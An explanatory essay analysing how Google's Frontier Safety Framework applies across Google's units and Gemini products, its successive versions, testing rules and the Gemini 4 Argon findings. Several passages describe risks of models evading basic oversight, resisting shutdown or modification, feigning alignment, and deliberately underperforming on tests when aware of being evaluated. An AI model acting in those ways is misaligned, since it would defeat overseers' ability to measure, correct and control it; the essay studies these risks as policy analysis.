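# Which Google organizations and products the Frontier Safety Framework binds

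## What is the Frontier Safety Framework, and which parts of Google handle Gemini?

The Frontier Safety Framework describes how Google tests its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it does when a model turns out to be dangerous. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first version in May 2024. In practice, the framework applies to the Gemini family of general-purpose models, which answer questions in Google Search, draft emails in Gmail, write code for software developers and power products that other companies sell.

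The Framework is a policy that Google wrote itself, not a law. Other AI companies have similar documents, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post in the newsletter frontierrisk, whose author works at GovAI, an AI governance research group.

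### What the Framework covers

The current edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers only severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. Google defines a frontier model as a large, general model whose abilities in reasoning and in acting on its own come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. The company's AI Principles and other policies cover lesser harms, such as an insulting chatbot or a garbled news summary, so a Gemini product can badly embarrass Google without breaching the Framework.

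Google has picked out four domains where it thinks severe harm is most likely to arise:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats:** a model helps someone to develop, prepare or carry out an attack.
- **Cyber:** a model gives the same kind of help with a cyber attack.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone misuses a model's powers of persuasion to change what people believe and do, with large-scale harm as the result. Google calls its work here exploratory.
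- **Machine-learning research and misalignment:** a model speeds up or automates AI research, or acts against the intentions of the people who run it, and society loses some of its ability to manage AI risks.

For each domain, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to a severe outcome, then works out the minimal set of abilities the model would need. That set defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are five CCLs. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift", meaning help beyond what they would have with no generative AI at all, to add expected harm on a severe scale. Cyber and manipulation have one level each, defined similarly. The other two levels concern AI research. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially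 faster than in the past, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

The framework also sets two lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. One is a lower version of the CBRN level. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, covers a model that understands the setting it runs in and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

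frontierrisk objects that the upper and lower levels in the CBRN domain differ only in the words "severe" and "significant", with no explanation of where one becomes the other. Google gives no figure for either term.

### From test to decision

Google divides the process into five steps, from identifying risks to deciding whether to accept those that remain. It identified the four domains in the first step and says it is still looking for more.

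Before Google first gives anyone outside the company access to a new frontier model, it runs a critical capability assessment, the full test of how close the model is to the CCLs and TCLs. Google allows an exception for some small, low-risk releases. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", which Google designs around particular threat scenarios. Testers try to give the model the extra software and computing power that a real user might add, because without them the model can seem less capable than it is. Each CCL also has a slightly lower alert threshold, to give Google some notice if a model might reach the CCL before the next full test. Google gives later versions of a model a lighter check, the material capability change assessment, to decide whether they need the full test again.

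If a model reaches a CCL, Google uses two kinds of safeguards. Deployment mitigations control how the model is used, and include training it to refuse, monitoring conversations, closing accounts and verifying users' identities. Security mitigations protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and run the model as they please. Google uses a security scale from RAND, an American research institute, that grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Google recommends Security Level 2+ for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, and levels 3 and 4 for the two on AI research.

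Google then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. For a model at a CCL, it must also produce a safety case, a written argument, open to review, that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Finally, what Google calls the "appropriate governance function" decides whether they have been. The Framework doesn't identify this function by name or job title. frontierrisk likewise criticizes the whole governance section because outsiders cannot learn from it who may block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

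Google may still release a model that reaches a CCL, but it must build safeguards and satisfy itself that they are enough. In judging misuse risk, Google may consider how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted that kind of misuse, and what other companies already offer. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weak safeguards, Google can reason that its own release adds little danger. The security levels are recommendations, and Google may decide that a different level of protection is adequate. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

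Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 is an example of this process. Its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers each misuse domain separately, then covers AI research and misalignment together under the heading "Loss of Control". According to the report's main finding, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* on thezvi, Google could not rule out that the model, before safeguards, was approaching the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the stealth TCL. Google added new safeguards and released the model in stages, first to trusted cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. On 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

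Mowshowitz thinks the practical decisions at the three leading laboratories have looked reasonable so far, but he worries about the method of running many tests and then judging the overall picture. He argues that it works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look careful. The five steps do not remove this dependence on Google's good faith.

### Four versions in two years

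Google DeepMind lists four editions of the Frontier Safety Framework on its website. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Each later edition made several changes, and the table lists one from each.

| Version | Date | One change |
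|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Introduced the CCLs |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended a security level for each CCL |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added a CCL for harmful manipulation |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added the TCLs |

The framework's treatment of misalignment changed the most. Version 2.0 dealt with "deceptive alignment", roughly when a model only appears to share its operators' aims. In version 3.0, as Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google added protocols for models that might interfere with attempts to direct, change or shut them down. It also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. That November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory topic, but version 3.1 merged it with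 machine-learning research. Version 3.1 also refers to "Google" where earlier editions referred to "Google DeepMind", which bears directly on whom the document commits.

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest edition. It was the newest on Google DeepMind's list on 23 September 2026, when Rijo wrote *Google raises security to level 2+*, and the October report on Argon uses the TCLs that version 3.1 introduced.

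### Who does what at Google

Alphabet is Google's publicly traded parent company, and Google is by far its largest business. Five units within Google matter for Gemini.

| Unit | What it handles |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Builds the Gemini models; since a reorganization in 2024, also runs the Gemini app |
| Knowledge and Information | Search, including AI Mode, its conversational form |
| Workspace | Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software |
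| Platforms and Devices | Android, Chrome and Google's own hardware, such as Pixel phones |
| Google Cloud | Computing and AI services for other organizations |

Google Cloud's main service for building on AI models is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google called it Vertex AI until 2026, so older contracts and technical documents use that name. Cloud took in $30.71 billion of Alphabet's $127.58 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 24 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Much of that revenue is unrelated to Gemini, but it gives an idea of how much of Google's business comes through customers who build things of their own.

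The units are less separate than a table suggests. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who announced Argon, is both a senior vice president of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect for all of Google. A rule for "Google DeepMind" and a rule for "Google" would therefore both concern him.

### How one model becomes many products

A Gemini model starts with one very large training run, which produces a set of weights. Google then trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests, and this stage can produce several versions from the same base. Product teams take a version, add standing instructions, connect it to their own data (such as a user's inbox or the web index), and filter its inputs and outputs. Two products can therefore behave quite differently even if they use much the same model.

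Argon's model card, a short public document in which Google describes the model and summarizes its safety tests, lists where Google released it: the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, the programming interface (API) through which developers send requests, the developer tools AI Studio and Antigravity, and Gemini for business. Consumers needed a paid subscription at first, as Engadget reported in *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

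Help Net Security reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) that Google planned a version without cyber guardrails for its trusted defenders and its own internal teams, while everyone else would wait for a version with them. A bank's security team and a Search subscriber could therefore both be using Argon, but with different safeguards.

The Framework applies to models, so it covers a product only through the model inside it. Google counts two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. One full test can therefore cover a dozen products, which is reasonable because repeating it for each would mostly measure the same thing. The risk is that a product team may end up with a version that is more capable than the one Google tested, or that has weaker filters than the testers assumed.

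Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon just two weeks after Argon's general release, and again gave the model first to a small group of cyber defenders. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes Kavukcuoglu describing Carbon as "building on" Argon. His phrase could describe either a new model or a further version of Argon, and which one Carbon is depends on the training run behind it.

### Three senses of "bind"

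The Framework can bind a product in three senses: Google has promised in the text to apply it to that product, Google applies it in practice, or someone outside the company could force Google to apply it. The same product can be bound in some of these senses but not others.

In a hypothetical case, Google runs the full test on a new Gemini model in March and releases it in the Gemini app. By June, engineers have trained a version further for Search so that it can carry out long research tasks on its own, and Google releases it to the public. The Framework covers this version because it comes from a frontier model and is available to people outside Google, so Google has promised to check whether the changes call for another full test. Nobody runs the check. A user learns of this and consults a lawyer, who tells her that the Framework is Google's own statement of policy and gives her no right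 to sue, so she cannot make Google keep its promise.

Google says that it "may" also apply the lighter check to models below the frontier, so a small model could get a safety test that Google never committed to giving it.

In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently violating promises, separate from the Frontier Safety Framework, that it had made to the US government and at international meetings. Google also would not answer directly when asked whether it had given the model to American or British government evaluators. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would accept a car or a plane being brought to market with safety questions left for later. Google did publish a model card for the preview version. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 9 May and states that the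 detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available.

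## Does the text commit Google DeepMind or the whole of Google?

The Frontier Safety Framework states almost every promise in the first person plural, and none of its four editions defines "we". If "we" means Google DeepMind, the promises bind only the laboratory that builds Gemini; if it means Google, they also bind the people who run Search and Gmail. The wording favors the second reading, but it is much less clear about who inside Google has to do the work.

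### Who "we" is in the four editions

The GovAI author who writes for frontierrisk is only partly right to say, in a footnote, that version 3.1 refers to "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind" and that this is a change from earlier versions.

The Frontier Safety Framework never uses the name "Google DeepMind" to identify who is making its promises. The name appears once in the main text of version 1.0, in a mention that the laboratory was already testing models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. It appears three times in version 2.0, each time in the title of an internal council. Google removed the name in version 3.0, in September 2025, one edition earlier than the footnote implies.

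All four editions of the Framework describe it as consistent with "our AI Principles", which are Google's principles. This also suggests that "we" meant Google from the start, but only weakly, because Google DeepMind uses the same phrase on its own web page about the Framework.

The footnote's point about the glossary is valid. Google added the glossary in version 3.1 and used it to define, for the first time, what counts as inside and outside the company.

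| Version | Where "Google DeepMind" appears | How Google uses its own name |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Once, about existing tests | For its wider safety practices |
| 2.0 | In the titles of two councils | Also for "Google models" |
| 3.0 | Nowhere | Also for researchers "at Google" and "non-Google" models |
| 3.1 | Nowhere | Also for "Google employees" and entities "outside of Google" |

The confusion is understandable, because Google DeepMind has always presented the Framework to the public. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) opens with the laboratory's achievements and then introduces "our" Framework. AGORA's archive entry for version 1.0 adds "Google DeepMind" to the original title. When an Axios reporter asked what Google was doing about manipulation, a Google DeepMind representative answered (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting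 shutdown*, 2025).

Google itself also calls the Framework its own. Its *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI, which opens with a foreword by the company's head of trust and safety, refers to "our latest Frontier Safety Framework". The credits in the Framework's first two editions include Kent Walker and James Manyika, two senior Google executives from outside Google DeepMind, alongside the laboratory's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Later editions have no credits.

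I would not put much weight on authorship, since a company's legal department may write a travel policy that the sales staff also have to follow. But a travel policy usually includes a statement that it applies to all employees, and the Framework has no such statement.

### The signature in Seoul

Google also made a related promise under its own name in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They pledged to evaluate their models for severe risks and adopt the necessary safeguards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The British government's list of signatories includes Google.

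The Framework was a few days old by then. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that Google DeepMind would discuss it in Seoul the following week, and METR credits it to Google DeepMind. So Google as a company promised to manage severe risks from its models, and the document it could cite in support came from Google DeepMind.

This gives limited support to the view that the Framework is how Google keeps a company-wide promise. Google DeepMind published the first edition before the Seoul summit, so it cannot have written that edition to carry out a pledge Google had not yet made. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, so the signature helps identify who made the promise but does not make it easier to enforce.

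### The clauses that set its reach

In section 1.1, on scope, Google does not include or exclude any product, business unit or subsidiary by name. The framework covers a frontier Gemini model in Android for the same reason it covers one in the Gemini app, and it makes no exception for Android.

The glossary defines an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google" and an internal deployment as a release restricted to Google employees. If Google DeepMind gives a new model to engineers in Search, that is an internal deployment, even though the model has left the laboratory. The full test is normally due before the first external deployment. If Google had defined "external" as outside Google DeepMind, the laboratory would have had to test the model before giving it to Search.

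The higher of the two CCLs on AI research is also defined in terms of Google, since it concerns automating the work of "any team of researchers at Google". In version 1.0, the equivalent level concerned the whole process of AI research and development and did not mention Google. A team in YouTube now counts as much as one in Google DeepMind, so whoever decides whether a model has reached this level needs information from across the company. "Any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model must be able to replace whichever team one picks, or that replacing one small team is enough, which would be a much lower threshold.

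In Section 4.1, which covers governance in three sentences, Google writes that it has "clearly defined" responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. It does not name any body, office or unit.

Google was more open about this in version 2.0, where it wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Its examples were the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council, which Legg led according to Google DeepMind (2025), would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the Framework. Google introduced the examples with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so it did not promise that any particular council would approve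 a plan. But the list showed that both the laboratory and the wider company had a part in the decision. Google removed all three names in version 3.0 and did not restore them when it added the governance section in 3.1.

### A rule about models, or a rule for a laboratory?

On a broad reading, the Frontier Safety Framework covers a model in every product that uses it. Google wrote in version 1.0 that it was addressing risks "at the model level", and in version 3.1 it applies safeguards "throughout the lifecycle of our models", which would include a model's use in Gmail.

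The list of safeguards also supports this reading because it includes account closures and identity checks. Google DeepMind can train a model to refuse, but it does not run Workspace accounts or sign up Google Cloud customers. Applying the full list across Google's products would require work from the units that run them.

On a narrow reading, the Framework states no duties for product heads. Suppose the head of Workspace wants to add an agent to Gmail, and the agent's model has reached the cyber CCL. Version 3.1 contains no instruction for her to request a test, wait for a decision or report an incident. The only decision-maker it mentions is the "appropriate governance function", and it doesn't specify whether that is someone in her own unit, someone in Google DeepMind or a committee above both.

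The two readings also differ over what counts as a deployment. Once a model has reached a CCL or TCL for misuse, the governance function must accept the remaining risk before any external deployment, which Google defines as a model release. If adding the model to Gmail counts as another release, the governance function must also accept the risk of the Gmail launch. If the model was released only once, when it first became available to developers, the Gmail launch needs no further acceptance. I think the first interpretation is better. Google writes of "deployments" in the plural and lists the scope of a deployment among the factors that affect the risk, which makes little sense if a single decision covers every later use.

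Google describes a practice somewhere between the two. In the February report, it says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while launches of applications built on those models go through centralized risk reviews and several forums of their own. Google also says it tests both models and products against its policies and frameworks. It doesn't say whether application reviewers check specifically against the Frontier Safety Framework, or whether they can send a model back to Google DeepMind for more tests.

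I think Google's promise covers the whole company, as the broad reading holds, but the narrow reading is right about what Google has told its staff. A company can owe a duty without publishing who must carry it out. The omission still matters because, if the Workspace launch goes ahead without a review, Google will have broken its promise and nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the fault lies with Workspace, Google DeepMind or a committee that failed to meet.

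### Other Alphabet companies, and models that Google only hosts

Google is one of several companies that Alphabet owns. Two others with an interest in AI are Waymo, which operates driverless cars, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. No edition of the Framework mentions Waymo, Isomorphic Labs or Alphabet.

Taken literally, the glossary places both companies outside Google, with no exception for sister companies. If Google gave Waymo a new frontier Gemini model before anyone else had it, that would be an external deployment, and Google would have to run the full test first. Google allows an exception for small, private releases to particular organizations, so it could skip the test if it judged the release low-risk.

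The Framework does not cover models that Waymo or Isomorphic Labs build for themselves. It is about "our models", and Google defines a frontier model by comparing it with "other Google models". A driving system or a model that only designs molecules would fail the definition anyway, because a frontier model must be general and capable of a wide range of tasks. Excluding molecule-design models is more concerning than excluding driving systems, since a specialized biology model could in principle help with a biological weapon even if it were useless at everything else. The same gap exists for specialized models that Google builds itself, although Google may choose to check those anyway.

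Alphabet provides some oversight through the AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet board members and senior Google managers. The council advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Google says the council offers perspectives and recommendations, but does not describe it as approving releases. The council does not extend the Framework to the rest of Alphabet.

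Google Cloud also sells access to other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude. Because Claude is not a Google model, the Framework does not require Google to test it for dangerous capabilities or write a safety case for it. Anthropic has its own policy for that. A Cloud customer who switches from Gemini to Claude is therefore using a model outside the Framework's scope, even if they stay on the same platform.

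### How firm the promises are

Google has moved in both directions on firmness since 2024.

| Subject | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | "aiming to evaluate" | "intend to evaluate" | "conduct" | "conduct" |
| Pausing when safeguards are not ready | "would put on hold", or take other steps | The plan "may involve" a pause | No such clause | No such clause |
| Releasing a model at a misuse CCL | Only with "appropriate" safeguards | General release only after approval | External release only after approval | External release only after approval |
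| Revisiting the Framework | "reviewed periodically" | Reviewed "periodically" | "updated at least once a year" | "reviewed at least once a year" |

In version 2.0, Google required approval of the safety case only before "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions. A preview arguably fell outside that rule even if millions of people could try it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in spring 2025, while version 2.0 was in force. In version 3.0, Google extended the rule to external deployments, so it covered such previews too.

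It also removed a caveat from version 2.0, in which Google had warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones. With that caveat, Google had promised very little, because it reserved the right not to adopt its own policy. The deletion may therefore be the most important change of wording in the series.

Version 3.1 also improved on 3.0 by deleting "for example" from the conditions for accepting a model at a CCL. In 3.0, Google would deem such a model acceptable "if, for example," it met certain conditions, which left room to accept a model on grounds that Google had not listed.

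Most of the lost commitments concern what happens when things go wrong. Google removed the early clause about pausing. It now makes further development of a model at a CCL conditional on adequate security, but does not say what it would do if security fell short. In version 3.0, it expressed confidence that its process could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, and in 3.1 it deleted "reliably". It also replaced the yearly update with a yearly review, which it can complete without changing the document.

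Four kinds of wording do most of the work in version 3.1:

- **"Will", or a plain present tense:** Google uses these for the central steps. It "will" apply the mitigation process to models that reach a misuse CCL or TCL, and it "conducts" the full test before a new frontier model's first external deployment.
- **"May":** Google may involve outside experts or governments, and it may change its approach as it learns more. It does not promise to consult anyone outside the company first.
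- **"Aim to":** if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This is weak wording for the worst case in the document.
- **"Recommend":** the security levels are recommendations to the whole field, Google included.

In the present tense, "we conduct" an assessment is closer to a description of Google's habits than to a promise. If the habit changed, the sentence would be false until someone edited it. Whether an outsider could do anything about that depends on the law rather than on the Framework.

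### Proportionality and weaker rivals

Even where the Frontier Safety Framework uses firm verbs, the commitment depends on Google's judgment. Google may release a model at a misuse CCL once it decides that the remaining risk is "acceptable". It calls proportionality "central" to deciding whether a safeguard is adequate, and says safeguards should match the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

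The Frontier Safety Framework allows two units to run the same model with different safeguards. For example, Google may decide that a private trial with a few companies poses much less risk than a public launch, and require less of it. That seems sensible, as long as someone reassesses the risk when the private trial becomes a feature in Search.

The allowance for rivals' weaker safeguards against misuse is harder to defend. One can reasonably argue that a refusal from Gemini prevents little harm if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google's products also reach many people who would never look for a rival's model, so the extra risk is not always small even when the same help is available elsewhere.

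For its CCLs on AI research, Google considers factors such as the model's own tendencies and past incidents, but does not list rivals' safeguards. For security in both areas, however, it may accept a lower level of protection if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

For the misuse comparison, the rival model only has to be "non-Google" and publicly deployed. The Frontier Safety Framework does not exclude other companies' models that Google sells. If Google Cloud offered one with weak protections against cyber misuse, Google could cite it as a reason to accept weaker protections on Gemini.

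## Which releases of a Gemini model must be tested?

Google must run the full test on every new frontier model, but on a later version only if the model has changed meaningfully. Whether a release needs the full test therefore depends largely on whether it counts as a new model or a new version of an old one.

### The rule as a series of questions

Version 3.1 of the Framework splits its testing rule across one section, a footnote and the glossary. Together, these amount to four questions.

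1. Is this a frontier model? If it is a narrow model, or falls well short of Google's other models, Google owes no test, though it "may" run the lighter check anyway.
2. Does it come from the same foundational training run as a model that Google has already tested? If not, it is a new model, and Google must run the full test before the first external deployment.
3. If it does share a training run, has it improved enough to need another full test? Google repeats the test if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.
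4. Is the release small, private and low-risk? If so, Google may skip the full test, on a condition discussed below.

Under question 3, a new version needs a full retest only if it meets both conditions. A version can therefore be much better at writing code and still not need one, if Google concludes that its case for accepting the risk still holds. That is sensible for a model far from every CCL. The glossary gives an example at the other extreme, a version that reaches a CCL the previous version had not reached.

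Google uses the material capability change assessment to spot such a change without running the full test. It assesses various checkpoints (saved copies of a model) when a round of further training ends, looking at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It "may" also run cut-down versions of its dangerous-capability tests. These should be compulsory, at least for models already close to a CCL, because extra training on laboratory procedures could make a model more useful to someone planning a biological attack while barely changing its score on a general benchmark.

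Google compares each version with the last checkpoint that went through the full test, not with the version released just before it. If five updates since that test each raise a score by three points, Google has to consider a 15-point rise at the fifth update, so it can't avoid a retest by improving the model in small steps.

Whether a model needs a new full test depends only on what it can do, so Google can loosen a model's filters without retesting it if its abilities stay the same. The rule on accepting the remaining risk partly covers this case, because weaker filters would change the judgment of whether that risk is acceptable for a model at a misuse CCL or TCL. Neither rule applies to a model below all the levels. Google reasons that such a model could not contribute much to a severe attack even without filters, but this depends on the test having measured the model's abilities accurately.

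### The exception for trusted testers

Google can skip the full test for a low-risk release, and its example is a release to "a small number of trusted testers". Its governance function must first decide that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. For a CCL, that decision includes a safety case. Google therefore can't rely on the group's small size alone and must show that releasing such a model to these users, under these conditions, would not create too much risk.

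However, Google doesn't set a maximum number of testers. According to Hindustan Times, Google's Fairwind Program for cyber defenders has 650 partners, including Accenture and CrowdStrike. A release to ten of them would easily fit the exception, but all 650, each with its own employees, would be hard to call a small number of testers, even if Google had vetted every company.

The exception also does not cover a later release that is no longer low-risk. If Google skips the full test for a private trial and then opens the model to the public, the public launch still requires the full test, because it is the first external deployment that does not qualify as low-risk. The Framework does not spell this out, but otherwise a trial with ten companies could exempt a launch to millions of people.

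### What counts as one model

Versions count as one model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". This is a better criterion than the product name, which would let marketing decisions determine what the safety staff had to test. Google could call two versions of one model "Gemini 4" and "Gemini 5", or give the same family name to models it trained separately.

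Outsiders can see the names of the models but not the training runs. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one, is also common among AI companies and creates unclear cases. The small model has its own training run but gets many of its abilities from the larger model. On the most natural reading, it is a new model and needs its own full test if it is at the frontier, though the word "primarily" leaves Google some room to argue otherwise.

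Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model's results on ordinary safety tests were consistent with those of Gemini 3 Pro. The card also covers dangerous capabilities. According to the entry *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google disclosed that 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL. So Google checked this release against at least one of its severe-risk levels rather than relying only on the older model's results.

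### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

The best-known complaint about Google's safety testing is actually about publication. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025. Fortune reported that Google boasted at the release that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

Google said it had not yet published a model card because the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google used experimental releases to gather feedback and would publish a card when the model became generally available. She also said Google had already tested the model's safety, including through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

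Google published a short model card in mid-April, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, criticized as meager. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might therefore stop publishing separate results for versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. In the card's May edition, Google repeated that it would publish one detailed technical report per family.

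In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises Google had made in Seoul, and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google told TIME that it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute.

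The critics were right about publication. People were already using the model while they waited for a basic account of its safety, and "experimental" is a weak excuse for a product that Google was advertising as its best. Google DeepMind still uses the label in *Model cards*, its index of published cards. The index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and in a footnote the laboratory explains that it released the model only as an experimental model.

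Bankston's fear about adapted versions has mostly not come true, at least for model cards. The same index has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, 2.5 Deep Think and many Flash models. But a card is much shorter than a technical report, so Google can publish a card for every version and still give the detailed evidence only once per model family.

Google very likely did test 2.5 Pro. The AI Agent Index, an academic database of AI agents, lists the tests Google eventually reported for the model, which included CBRN, cyber, autonomy and deceptive alignment. Google also disclosed in its technical report on the 2.5 series that the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyber. But these later reports don't establish how much testing Google had finished by the day of release in March, the date that would matter under the current rule.

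The edition of the Framework in force at the time was less firm about testing than version 3.1. Under version 3.1, the "experimental" label would not change whether the model must be tested. Offering the model to the public is an external deployment, and the exception covers only small, private releases.

Version 3.1 would not have helped with publication, because Google doesn't promise in it to publish a model card or any other public report for each release. Google could run the full test, launch the model and publish nothing for three weeks without breaking the Framework, though other promises or the law might require it to publish sooner.

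### What Google found when it tested Gemini 4 Argon

Argon is the easiest Gemini 4 model to classify. Google presents it as a new frontier model in its model card, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi, so it needed the full test.

The first, restricted release came on 30 September 2026, according to Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. This was already an external deployment, because the cyber defenders who received Argon were outside Google. Google therefore had to finish the full test by then or rely on the exception for trusted testers. That exception was no longer available by the general release on 13 October.

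Google published its long safety report with the wider release, alongside a blog post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Outsiders therefore know when the findings became public, but not when Google reached them.

The table sets out the results for every CCL and TCL, all for the model without its safeguards.

| Level | What Google reported for Argon |
|---|---|
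| CBRN CCL | Could not rule out that Argon was approaching it, for biological information |
| CBRN TCL | Assessed it separately, but did not flag it in the summary |
| Cyber CCL | Could not rule out that Argon was approaching it |
| Harmful manipulation CCL | Assessed it, but did not flag it in the summary |
| AI research acceleration CCL | Found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research |
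| AI research automation CCL | Found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Could not rule out that Argon was approaching it |

The summary of the most serious findings doesn't flag manipulation, which suggests that Google was less worried about it. The report's structure also suggests this, since it has sections on how well Google's safeguards work against cyber and CBRN misuse but none for manipulation. The summary doesn't flag the lower CBRN level, "significant", either. But this is not good evidence that Argon was safely below that level, because a model close to the severe level would normally be at or near the significant level as well.

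"Cannot rule out approaching" is also an awkward phrase, because it doesn't make clear whether Google thought Argon had reached the CCL or only crossed an alert threshold. If Argon had only crossed an alert threshold, Google would need to investigate further and draw up a response plan. A safety case would be due only if Argon had reached the CCL itself. Google cautiously added safeguards anyway, but a plain "reached" or "not reached" would make it much easier to check whether Google followed its own rule.

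Google seems to have treated Argon as if it had reached the TCL for misalignment. The report includes a broad assessment of loss-of-control risks, and the Framework calls for such assessments periodically once a model reaches that level.

Google did more than the Framework required in other ways. It arranged independent outside testing in all three misuse domains, although it promises only that it "may" involve outsiders. It also added an assessment of how far AI had automated machine-learning research within Google DeepMind. This assessment is narrower than the automation CCL, which covers teams across Google, but the difference may be small because Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models.

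Mowshowitz's criticisms give some reason to doubt the results. He was frustrated that the report contained many scores he had no way to interpret. He also thinks Google sometimes switched the older model it used for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Mowshowitz is more concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, which was much higher in Argon than in earlier models. He sees mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. If a model deliberately underperforms during tests, Google could set too low a baseline for judging later versions. Google did check for this in its CBRN tests, so it at least recognized the problem.

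### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November, seven weeks after it first made Argon available outside the company. Carbon is for the hardest and longest tasks, Hydrogen is for fast everyday use, and Neon is for uses in between.

The Tribune's *Gemini 4 Carbon opens to developers, enterprises with advanced AI capabilities* reported Carbon's wider release on 10 November. Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Hydrogen* gives 12 November for Hydrogen, and Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon* gives 18 November for Neon. The scores in the table combine results from several benchmarks and come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

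| Model | First release outside Google | Wider release | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 50 |
| Carbon | Late October | 10 November | 59 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | 51, or 54 at its highest setting |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | 61 at its highest setting |

The scores are useful for deciding whether a model is at the frontier, and all four models are. However, the settings differ, and the scores do not measure danger.

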